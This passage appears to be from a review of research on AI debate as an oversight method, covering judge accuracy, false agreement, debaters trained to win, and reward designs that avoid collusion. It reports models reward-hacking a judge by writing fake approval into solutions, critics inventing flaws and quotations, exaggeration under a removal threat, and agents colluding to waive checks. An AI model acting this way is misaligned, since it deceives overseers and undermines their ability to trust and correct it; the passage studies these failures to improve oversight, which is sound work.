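On average, a judge would have done slightly better by ignoring both protocols and always accepting the stronger adviser's answer, but a real overseer may not know which adviser is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran the comparison on a smaller sample in which each adviser was right about half the time, so always following the same one would give roughly 50% accuracy. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution gave about 59% and competitive debate about 42%. The 59% is better evidence that the discussion itself helped, because the judge couldn't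 have reached it by following one adviser throughout.

### When the agreed answer is wrong

The debaters in disagreement resolution agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the debaters had agreed on the right answer, which they failed to do more than a third of the time.

In each of these false agreements, one of the debaters had started with the right answer and given it up. GPT-4o changed its answer on 86% of its turns, moving from wrong to right on 50% and from right to wrong on 36%. The GPT-4o and Claude pair did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, where they settled on the wrong answer about 60% of the time.

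The debaters' stated confidence gave little indication of when their answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then squared the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Scores were close to 0.1 when a debater ended its turn with the right answer and close to 0.5 when it ended with a wrong one. They interpret the low scores as a sign of good calibration, but a model that always reported high confidence would produce a similar pattern, scoring 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

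Other researchers have found false agreement in discussions that have no judge. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which a group of models disagreed at first. After three rounds, all the models agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%. On some of these questions, no model may have started with the right answer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Jiang and colleagues' result. Still, it shows that an overseer shouldn't stop a discussion or trust its result merely because the models agree.

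Conformity can be strong even when every member of the group is the same model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of the same small model discussed hard maths and knowledge questions. With some models, copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and conformity was already high when each copy saw only two others' answers. The copies did better when each reconsidered its own answer alone.

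A model may change its answer because it read a good argument or because it conformed to its peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these two possibilities by starting from the same initial answers and comparing how a model responds when it sees only its peers' positions and when it also sees their reasoning. Jiang and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results don't show how many of GPT-4o's changes came from persuasion and how many from conformity.

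Adding judges may not solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss a debate before deciding. On panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with right answers had been more confident at the start. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

False agreement does the most harm when the judge could have settled the dispute. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as debaters and compared judges of three levels of ability. Disagreement resolution beat competitive debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but competitive debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. These differences are small and come from a single pair of debaters, but they make sense because a capable judge can learn from a disagreement that early agreement would hide.

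### Competing to survive

Both studies described above asked debaters to persuade a judge but didn't threaten them with consequences for failing. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) added such a threat in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform". In the same prompt, they told the model that the first priority was to complete the task. In the comparison condition, models discussed the task without the threat.

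The debaters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models at the time. In each round, every model read the discussion so far and submitted its own proposal. The tasks were answering a difficult search question, writing a research proposal, and writing a short persuasive essay.

Ma and colleagues measured what they call over-competition by having another model score each proposal for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about its own merits, and aggressiveness towards rivals, then averaging the four scores. For the essays and research proposals, they also measured factuality by extracting individual claims, searching the web for evidence, and having a model rate each claim as false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1). The last column in the table shows results with an added "fair judge", a model that scored the proposals after every round and pointed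 out their weaknesses.

| | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search questions: over-competition** | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **Search questions: accuracy** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Research proposals: over-competition** | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| **Research proposals: factuality** | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| **Essays: over-competition** | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| **Essays: factuality** | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

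The threat raised over-competition on all three tasks, and much more on the two that have no single right answer. Exaggeration was the largest component on every task. Factuality fell by about half for the essays and by almost two-thirds for the research proposals. The essays also tended to drift off topic over successive rounds, although the research proposals drifted slightly less than before.

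A higher over-competition score could reflect some legitimate criticism as well as hostility. The score's definition of aggressiveness includes presenting a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, which a useful critic also does when those ideas really are incomplete. The drop in factuality is stronger evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on tone.

The fair judge reduced over-competition everywhere and recovered part of the lost factuality. But it halved accuracy on the search questions, from 0.20 to 0.10, and with a larger group of ten models, accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require. The judge was also instructed to reward answers for displaying confidence, which may have contributed to the drop.

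In another version, the models voted each round for the worst proposal, and the model that wrote it left the group. On the essays, the score for scapegoating, or reviewing a rival harshly to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. Competition can therefore distort peer review as well as debate.

Ma and colleagues describe each model's aim as a weighted sum of doing the task well and beating the others, which resembles Young's payoff with its competitive bonus. But they didn't reward the models this way or measure the weights, so the experiment can't locate Young's threshold.

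### How much of the difference comes from competition?

Chen and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of trying to win than Jiang and colleagues' does, because its debaters defended opposite answers in both the competitive and collaborative versions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the collaborating debaters could also change their answers and stop early, and the judge read two final positions instead of a five-round argument. A weak judge might have done better just because it had less to read. Debaters defending a wrong answer for five rounds also had to keep producing arguments for it, whether or not they wanted to win.

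An opponent doesn't have to defend a fixed position. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) had two expert models each argue only for its own answer, so they debated only when their answers differed. Across six tasks, this method consistently outperformed a single expert. Elasky and colleagues likewise let their critic agree with the proposer. On the three pairings where the critic helped, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. On programming problems, they also tried adding a second independent consultant, but this didn't close the gap.

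Almost all of that benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time on these pairings. One independent critique may therefore be enough for an overseer who only needs a verdict, and it gives the models no chance to talk each other into a false agreement. The judge still has to check the critique. On one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

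Debaters can also oppose each other without competing. One of the prompts in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tells debaters to attack every position, "including your own", and to agree only if they are convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. This prompt would count as adversarial, but it gives no debater a reason to mislead. The competitive conditions of Chen and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues combine criticism with the goal of winning, so their poor results are not evidence against criticism.

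Competitive debate also looks better with newer models. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, debate made human judges more accurate, whereas consultancy barely changed their accuracy (51% before and 49% after). Among model judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. Neither this experiment nor Elasky and colleagues' included a collaborative version, so we can't tell from them whether collaboration would have worked better. They do show that the heavy losses Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, aren't inevitable.

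To be worth using, collaboration also has to do better than a single good model, which takes less compute. In *SLMJury* (2026), groups of small models judged whether answers were right. Every group that debated did worse than its strongest member, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The best three-model panel that voted without debating beat the best individual judge by only 0.06 points, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Together with Chen and colleagues' gains of two or three points, this suggests that the choice of models may matter as much as the instructions they receive.

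None of these experiments tests whether debaters can combine what they know into a better answer than either could give alone. Chen and colleagues' judge chose between "error" and "no error". In disagreement resolution, a debater could only keep its own answer or adopt the other's, so the debaters in the patient example could have agreed on either flawed plan but not on the best one. Ma and colleagues' open-ended tasks allowed such combinations, but a factuality score doesn't measure whether an essay or proposal makes good use of several models' knowledge.

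The experiments also varied only the models' instructions, not their rewards, so a model told to win gained nothing by winning. The effect of such instructions is hard to predict. Ma and colleagues' threat transformed the tone of the discussion, but when Jiang and colleagues told a debater to favour agreement or to resist it, accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%. Instructions can also lose their effect when a model is trained with rewards, as happened with Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker", which stopped conceding as training went on. A debater prompted to collaborate might likewise stop collaborating if it were trained on its share of the judge's votes. Lechner and colleagues call training with cooperating debaters promising but underexplored.

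## What models learn when they are trained to win debates

Training a model to win changes how it argues in every later debate, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation. Early experiments suggested that getting better at winning would also help the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the experimenters made debaters more persuasive without training them, by having them write several arguments and submit the strongest, or criticise and rewrite their own drafts. They rated the debaters by their wins, using the Elo scale from chess, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Giving a lone consultant the same help made judges less accurate, probably because nobody replied to its improved arguments for wrong answers.

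Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on which arguments had won. When other researchers had trained debaters earlier, judges' accuracy hadn't improved significantly, but this time it rose as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade had no such effect.

In both experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so they could help the judge just by quoting it. When everyone has the same information, the results are less clear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which debate didn't consistently do better than a judge who answered alone.

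These experiments all measured how often the judge was right, but an overseer who plans to keep only the trained model's first answer needs to know whether training improves that answer.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues measured this in their Alice and Bob experiments on competition mathematics problems. One model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems. Alice starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so for most of training a weaker model judges a stronger one. A company would be in a similar position if it used last year's model to train this year's.

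The experimenters compared RLAIF and debate with a third version, in which a program checks Alice's final answer against the answer key. This gives a rough upper limit on what training with a model judge could achieve.

| Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

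Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a model judge instead of the answer key. The debate figure comes from four training runs, the RLAIF figure from three, and the answer-key figure from only one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

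### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

The difference of two percentage points understates what an overseer would gain from debate. Under RLAIF, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while Alice's reward kept rising. An overseer could get the 72.6% only by stopping at the peak, which can't be found without an answer key. Research reports have no answer key, so the overseer would see the reward rising and would probably train for too long. In the debate runs, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so stopping late reduced it much less.

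Accuracy fell under RLAIF as the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues track this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

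Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 gives 75 correct verdicts, but a model can't learn from its votes because they contain no information about which solutions are right. Its MCC is zero by convention. A judge that approves 70 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones gives 85 correct verdicts and has an MCC of about 0.58, and a model can learn from its votes. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

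In the transcripts of runs without an opponent, Alice misled the judge by writing imaginary comments into her solutions, in the voice of the judge or of Bob, the absent opponent. Her answer to the secretary puzzle, for example, includes the remark "Bob can't find flaws". About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all of them did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

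Tricks like this easily carry over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded using the answer key learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones. The model rewarded by the judge kept more of its reward gains on new problems. Mathematical skills are often specific to one kind of problem, whereas the judge's weaknesses are probably much the same on all of them, so a trick learned on a few problems can work on the rest.

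Some of debate's stability may come from slower training. The experimenters cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter for the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay a collapse. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because early debate runs without a limit on the length of Bob's critiques did collapse, although those runs may have used different settings. An RLAIF run at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate itself.

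### What winning taught the critic

Late in training, some of Bob's critiques usefully pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and these objections often convinced the judge. In other cases he quibbled instead of conceding, although the "Honest Broker" prompt warned him that misleading the judge would be "a direct failure of your role".

In a blog post about the experiments, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob's intended role to that of a defence attorney, who makes the strongest available case whether or not the client is guilty. They found that the trained Bob fell short of this, using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject solutions for containing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

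Bob also has the advantage of moving second. He can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while her solution has to withstand any attack he might choose. This is partly intended, since it pushes Alice towards solutions with few weaknesses. But it does harm when Bob can win even if her solution has no real weakness.

Alice also learned to ignore instructions that conflicted with the reward, with better results. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told her to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she complied, though she sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she abandoned the instruction, probably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win votes than defending a mistake. She reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both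 with and without Bob.

Training doesn't always overcome a bad instruction, however. When the experimenters told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge believed him. The reward discouraged dishonesty only when it lost votes. These tests were also fairly mild, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

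### Limiting the critic's words

After the collapse in the runs without a length limit, Kenton and colleagues came to think that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They therefore limited everything after Alice's solution to 50, 100 or 150 words, stated the limit in the prompt, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length.

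All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit restricts good critiques as well as bad ones. Bob's objection to the cubic equation fitted easily into 100 words because he only had to point out one false assumption. An error that depends on several steps of a long argument might take much more space to explain, and a critic that can't explain it within the limit may do better with a short, emphatic bluff. The limit also reduces only what Bob can gain from length. He can still exploit the judge's bias toward confidence or capital letters.

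### Weaker judges and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the judge's own ability mattered by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely on the debaters' arguments.

RLAIF did worst with the weakened judge. Adding a critique made the verdicts more reliable, and letting Alice rebut the critique improved them again. Her solutions also became more accurate at each step. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose performance was already stable without it.

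The arguments themselves got worse. Bob relied mainly on bluffs, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. When he was right, he had usually caught her miscopying something. Alice answered with bold type, capitals and accusations. Her rebuttals still seem to have helped, since with them the judge paid more attention to mathematical details. Perhaps even a rude denial makes a false accusation easier to reject.

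### Draws, fixed critics and competition without criticism

Bob gets no reward for confirming a solution that receives every vote. A draw that gave each debater half the reward, for example, would give him less reason to invent a flaw in a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which did about as well as RLAIF or worse. They don't identify the cause. The judge may have called a draw whenever it was unsure, which would have reduced the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions.

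Training Alice with a fixed critic was also no better than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both sides together is essential.

They also tried making Alice's solutions compete with each other. The judge read two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. In this preliminary experiment, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than under ordinary RLAIF, because the judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness. These rewards were constant-sum too, but neither solution criticized the other. Competition by itself increased the pressure to please the judge, so the benefit of debate seems to come from having an opponent who points out mistakes.

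### Paying the critic for the right verdict

A more direct remedy is to reward Bob only when the judge reaches the correct verdict. He then gains from confirming correct solutions as well as refuting wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this by holding Alice's solutions fixed and using the answer key to calculate Bob's reward.

They first tested whether Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones by rewarding him for classifying them himself. He learned to do this reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge. A lack of mathematical ability was therefore not the only obstacle.

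Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy for Bob to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. The judge's standard instructions may also have contributed, because they include a warning that Bob's task is to find flaws even in correct solutions. If that warning was used in these runs, the judge had a reason to discount an honest critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a judge being stubborn in this way. A program gave the right output for every input of 1 or more but failed on 0, and the critic correctly said so. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which it wrongly attributed a special rule for 0 to the program, then rejected the objection with high confidence. A critic trained on that verdict would learn that a true, specific and easily checked objection isn't rewarded.

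### Better answers despite worse verdicts

A solver can improve even when its critic misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on an easier set of competition problems. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
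|---|---|---|
| **Problems** | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
| **Solver's reasoning** | Long private reasoning allowed | Limited to 768 tokens |
| **Critique length** | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words |
| **Solver's accuracy** | Rose, then held steady | Rose throughout |
| **Judge's verdicts** | Stayed reliable for much longer than under RLAIF | Got worse as the critic improved |

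With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen solver's accuracy ended up between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emphatic language. It often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These tactics took longer to work on a stronger judge.

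Answers can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training compares several solutions to the same problem. It favours right solutions as long as they win more often than wrong ones, even if both usually lose. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge swayed by the critic approves only 8 of those and 1 of the 20 wrong ones. Only 27 of the 100 verdicts are correct, but a right solution has a 10% chance of winning and a wrong one a 5% chance, so training still favours right solutions. If the critic became so persuasive that both chances fell to the same level, the solver would learn nothing more about correctness. Something like this may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

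The differences in setup make it hard to say why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better. Their critic had much less room to write, which is probably part of the reason, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on problem difficulty. Because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement, so some of its later gain may have come from learning to reason briefly. The published Qwen results also come from a single random seed.

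### Does the critic need training?

If training makes critics bluff, an overseer might prefer to leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then scored the debates. To imitate a solver that had learned to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if the solver wrote ten solutions and submitted the one most likely to persuade the judge. They did the same for a critic choosing among ten critiques.

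This method can strengthen one debater at a time. On programming problems with no critic, selecting the solutions the judge favored lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect and also helped on formal proofs. Selecting the critic's most damaging critique made almost no further difference. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

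This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic was no better than RLAIF, but the solvers were optimized to very different degrees. Choosing the best of ten solutions can only bring out habits the model already has. Thousands of training updates can create new habits, such as the impersonations that filled Alice's solutions, and spread them from one problem to the next. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough when the solver's best solution is picked from ten, but easily exploited by a solver trained for thousands of updates. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also say that training a critic might start to matter only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one.

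Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic's value can also depend on the judge's instructions. When they encouraged one judge to be sceptical, it rejected many more right answers without becoming much better at catching wrong ones. A simpler prompt reduced the apparent benefit of debate for that pair of models, but the benefit remained statistically significant. The researchers did not train any models, and they caution that better verdicts don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

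### Training prover-estimator debate

In all these experiments, the debaters can argue more or less as they like, an approach that Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Prover-estimator debate leaves less room for rhetoric, because the estimator can respond only with probabilities, but its guarantees assume that the players find their best strategies.

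In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether small language models could learn to play the debate game. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. A much stronger model, standing in for a human, checked the last claim in each debate.

Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The estimator's scores fluctuated widely throughout training and didn't steadily improve. In a sample debate, it stayed close to 50% on every claim, even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the starting model stayed almost flat. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger claim they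 were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach, and argue that this problem is structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment doesn't establish that. Their own list of likely causes includes small models and shallow debates. They also updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it got about 20 updates in a run of 100. They say in their summary that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned much. They did find that models this small can't yet break a claim into relevant parts or put sensible probabilities on them, and the incentives can't have any effect until models can do both. They say that the results don't refute the protocol.

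### One right answer and no private knowledge

In both mathematics experiments, a competitive reward improved the solver's answers but made many of the critic's arguments worse. An overseer who uses only the answers benefits from this, but anyone who hoped to read the debates for advice is worse off.

The result also comes from problems with one right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in less clear-cut tasks, where the judge can't rely on a calculation. Even in mathematics, they checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as a success.

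These experiments also gave the debaters nothing to combine. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, Alice and Bob read the same problem, and Bob can't propose a better answer.

Suppose an overseer used this method for the patient with an infection, showing Alice the kidney tests and Bob the list of current medicines. Bob would win by pointing out that antibiotic X interacts with the blood thinner. Over many cases, Alice might learn that Y is usually the safer choice. She still couldn't tell which patients were taking a blood thinner, because she writes the only answer that counts before Bob says anything.

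## Changing the reward without inviting collusion

If a bonus for winning stops debaters from combining what they know, the obvious remedy is to make them compete less by having them share part of the reward. But sharing gives them a common interest, so they may collude by not pointing out each other's mistakes. A constant-sum reward leaves little room for this, since a debater that ignores a flaw in its opponent's case loses votes. Both debaters could still welcome the same gamble, such as confusing the judge, if each wrongly expected to come out ahead.

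### Why debaters might keep quiet

Suppose an overseer makes both debaters lose if a debate is inconclusive. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) quotes Vojtěch Kovařík's argument against such rules, in which a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

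Suppose the debaters start with even chances, the winner gets 1, and naming the flaw raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 points whenever the judge is not confused. A debater who says nothing can expect 0.5. One who names the flaw wins 55% of the 90% of debates in which the judge is not confused, for an expected reward of 0.495. If a confused judge declares a draw and splits the reward, that adds 0.05, bringing the total to 0.545, so the debater does better by speaking up. If both get nothing when the judge is confused, the total stays at 0.495, so the debater does better by keeping quiet. An opponent who has noticed a similar flaw in the debater's own proposal has the same reason to keep quiet.

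Kovařík and Carey describe this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect the same incentive to arise if both debaters earn a reward when both answers seem good.

### The range in which a bonus works

We can combine this argument with Young's competitive bonus, though neither Kovařík nor Young makes this calculation. Suppose both debaters receive the judge's score for the joint output. If one debater names a flaw that the judge had missed, that score falls by d and the debater who named the flaw receives a bonus of λ.

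B moves last. Whatever A has done, B gains λ and loses d by naming a flaw, so it names one only if λ > d. A's choice doesn't affect B's, so A makes the same comparison. If λ < d, both stay silent without any promise or threat.

Combining knowledge, however, requires λ < R − P. If the same bonus has to do both jobs, it must satisfy

d < λ < R − P.

In the running example, R − P is 0.3. Any bonus between 0.1 and 0.3 works if d is 0.1, but no bonus works if d is 0.4. If the debaters take turns, a relative bonus, which one debater gains at the other's expense, raises the upper limit to R − S, which is 0.8. The lower limit stays the same.

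| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Young's bonus, taking turns** | 0.1 to 0.3 | None |
| **Relative bonus, taking turns** | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| **Either bonus, simultaneous moves** | 0.1 to 0.15 | None |

The last row uses the stricter limit of 0.15 for debaters who can't see each other's choices.

The more the judge overrates the flawed work, the larger d is. A perfect judge would already have counted the flaw, so d would be zero, and d could even be negative if the debaters can repair the flaw once somebody names it. The range is therefore narrowest when the judge overrates the work most and so most needs help.

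An overseer who rewards debaters based on votes faces the same trade-off. Suppose the reward gives quality a weight of α and the share of votes a weight of 1 − α. Naming a flaw that moves two of eight votes adds 0.25(1 − α) to a debater's reward through votes and subtracts αd through quality. If d is 0.1, the debater names the flaw as long as quality has less than about 71% of the weight. Debaters combine their knowledge only if quality has at least 38%, so weights between 38% and 71% achieve both. If d is 0.4, the upper limit also falls to 38%, and that range disappears.

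### What silence can mean

Language models can learn to judge each other leniently. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and messages were limited to 200, so every acceptance broke the rules. Agents earned 10 points when their verdict matched the actual quality of the work, which usually gave accepting the higher expected score.

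Pairs that never received this reward never both accepted. Cahyono took rewarded pairs that had begun to accept each other's work and told them the reward had stopped. They kept accepting in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case.

These agents had waived a check they couldn't carry out, which is milder than what Kovařík describes. They weren't hiding faults they had seen, since they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces when Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer who tries a shared reward and then withdraws it may not get the old behaviour back. Starting each debate with no memory of the last would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't remove a habit that training had built into the debaters' weights.

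An overseer also can't infer collusion from silence alone. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that set prices. Two sellers who both charge a high price are running a cartel only if each would respond to the other's price cut by making it unprofitable, and an observer can't tell from the prices whether they would.

A debater might ignore a flaw because pointing it out could provoke retaliation, because doing so earns too little reward, or because it didn't detect the flaw. To tell these causes apart, an overseer could plant a flaw and first reward the model just for finding it. If the model finds the flaw but doesn't mention it in debate, the overseer could have one debater point out the other's flaw and see whether the other responds with criticisms it had withheld. If it doesn't, a larger bonus for pointing out flaws may be enough. Kovařík and Carey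 suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, though they warn that it may be harder to judge than the first. Colluding debaters would also have the same reason to stay silent in the second debate.

### A smaller bonus

The simplest way to weaken competition is to reward both debaters for the quality of the joint output and add only a small bonus for competing.

The overseer then has to score quality, which is the task it needed help with. It also has to choose λ without knowing R, P or d. Practice tasks could help with this choice. The overseer could plant flaws and raise the bonus until the debaters name the flaws. It could then split relevant facts between the debaters and check that they still combine them. If no bonus passes both tests, the range is probably empty.

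Debaters can game this reward by jointly flattering the judge. With no bonus, both debaters receive the judge's score, which amounts to RLAIF. Under that reward, Alice learned to write the judge's approval into her own solutions. A small bonus gives a debater some reason to expose such a trick, but exposing it also lowers the score they share. The better the trick works, the larger d is, and the less likely the trick is to be exposed.

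Young doesn't test a smaller bonus, and the draws that Kenton and colleagues allowed, another way of softening competition, brought no improvement over RLAIF.

### Making it worthwhile to concede

Demski proposes scoring each statement as it is made. A debater gets +1 for an apparently decisive reply to the previous statement, and its opponent gets −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after each turn. In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found.

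| Move | AI 1's total | AI 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 suggests buying a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2 objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| AI 1 replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are health-conscious | −1 | −1 |
| AI 2 concedes | −1 | −1 |

If only the final verdict counted, AI 2 would lose nothing by trying a dishonest reply instead of conceding. Under Demski's scoring, such a reply gains 1 point at once and loses 2 if AI 1 refutes it. If AI 1 would refute it 80% of the time, lying has an expected value of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and AI 2 should concede. A penalty of only 1 wouldn't be enough, because the expected value would then be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With that penalty, lying would always have a positive expected value, since the debate might end before AI 1 can answer and refutation is therefore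 never certain.

With this scoring, the overseer needs no answer key and judges one statement at a time. Demski adds that training could focus on each statement and the reply to it, which would give debaters less reason to plan many moves ahead.

But the penalty that deters lies can also deter true objections. A debater who exposes a lie gains 1 but then loses 2 if the liar responds with another convincing falsehood, so it should keep quiet if it thinks the chance of this is more than half. Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on Demski's essay. The first debater could open with a lie and the second could concede, whereas under a constant-sum reward the second would have nothing to lose by objecting.

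The scoring also gives the debaters the shared interest that worried Kovařík, because each successful objection lowers their combined score by 1. If AI 2 had accepted the kitten immediately, each would have finished with 0 instead of −1. An overseer would have trouble spotting such collusion, because honest debaters also concede early when they have no good objection.

Shah's broader criticism was that the scoring may be unnecessary, because a long enough constant-sum debate already favours honesty if honest arguments eventually leave a liar with no convincing reply. If every argument has a convincing reply, no score based on the judge's reactions can single out the honest ones. Demski conceded that the claimed advantage depends on odd assumptions under which debate looks unpromising anyway, but hoped that honest replies would be easier to find in training. The essay offers no experiment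 and leaves open how to train debaters to reach the honest equilibrium.

The scoring helps joint work in one way, because it can reward a debater for building on the other's proposal. Suppose A proposes antibiotic X for the patient with an infection, at a reduced dose because of their kidneys. B can reply that X interacts with the blood thinner and propose Y at A's reduced dose. B scores +1 for a plan that uses both facts, and A has no true objection to it.

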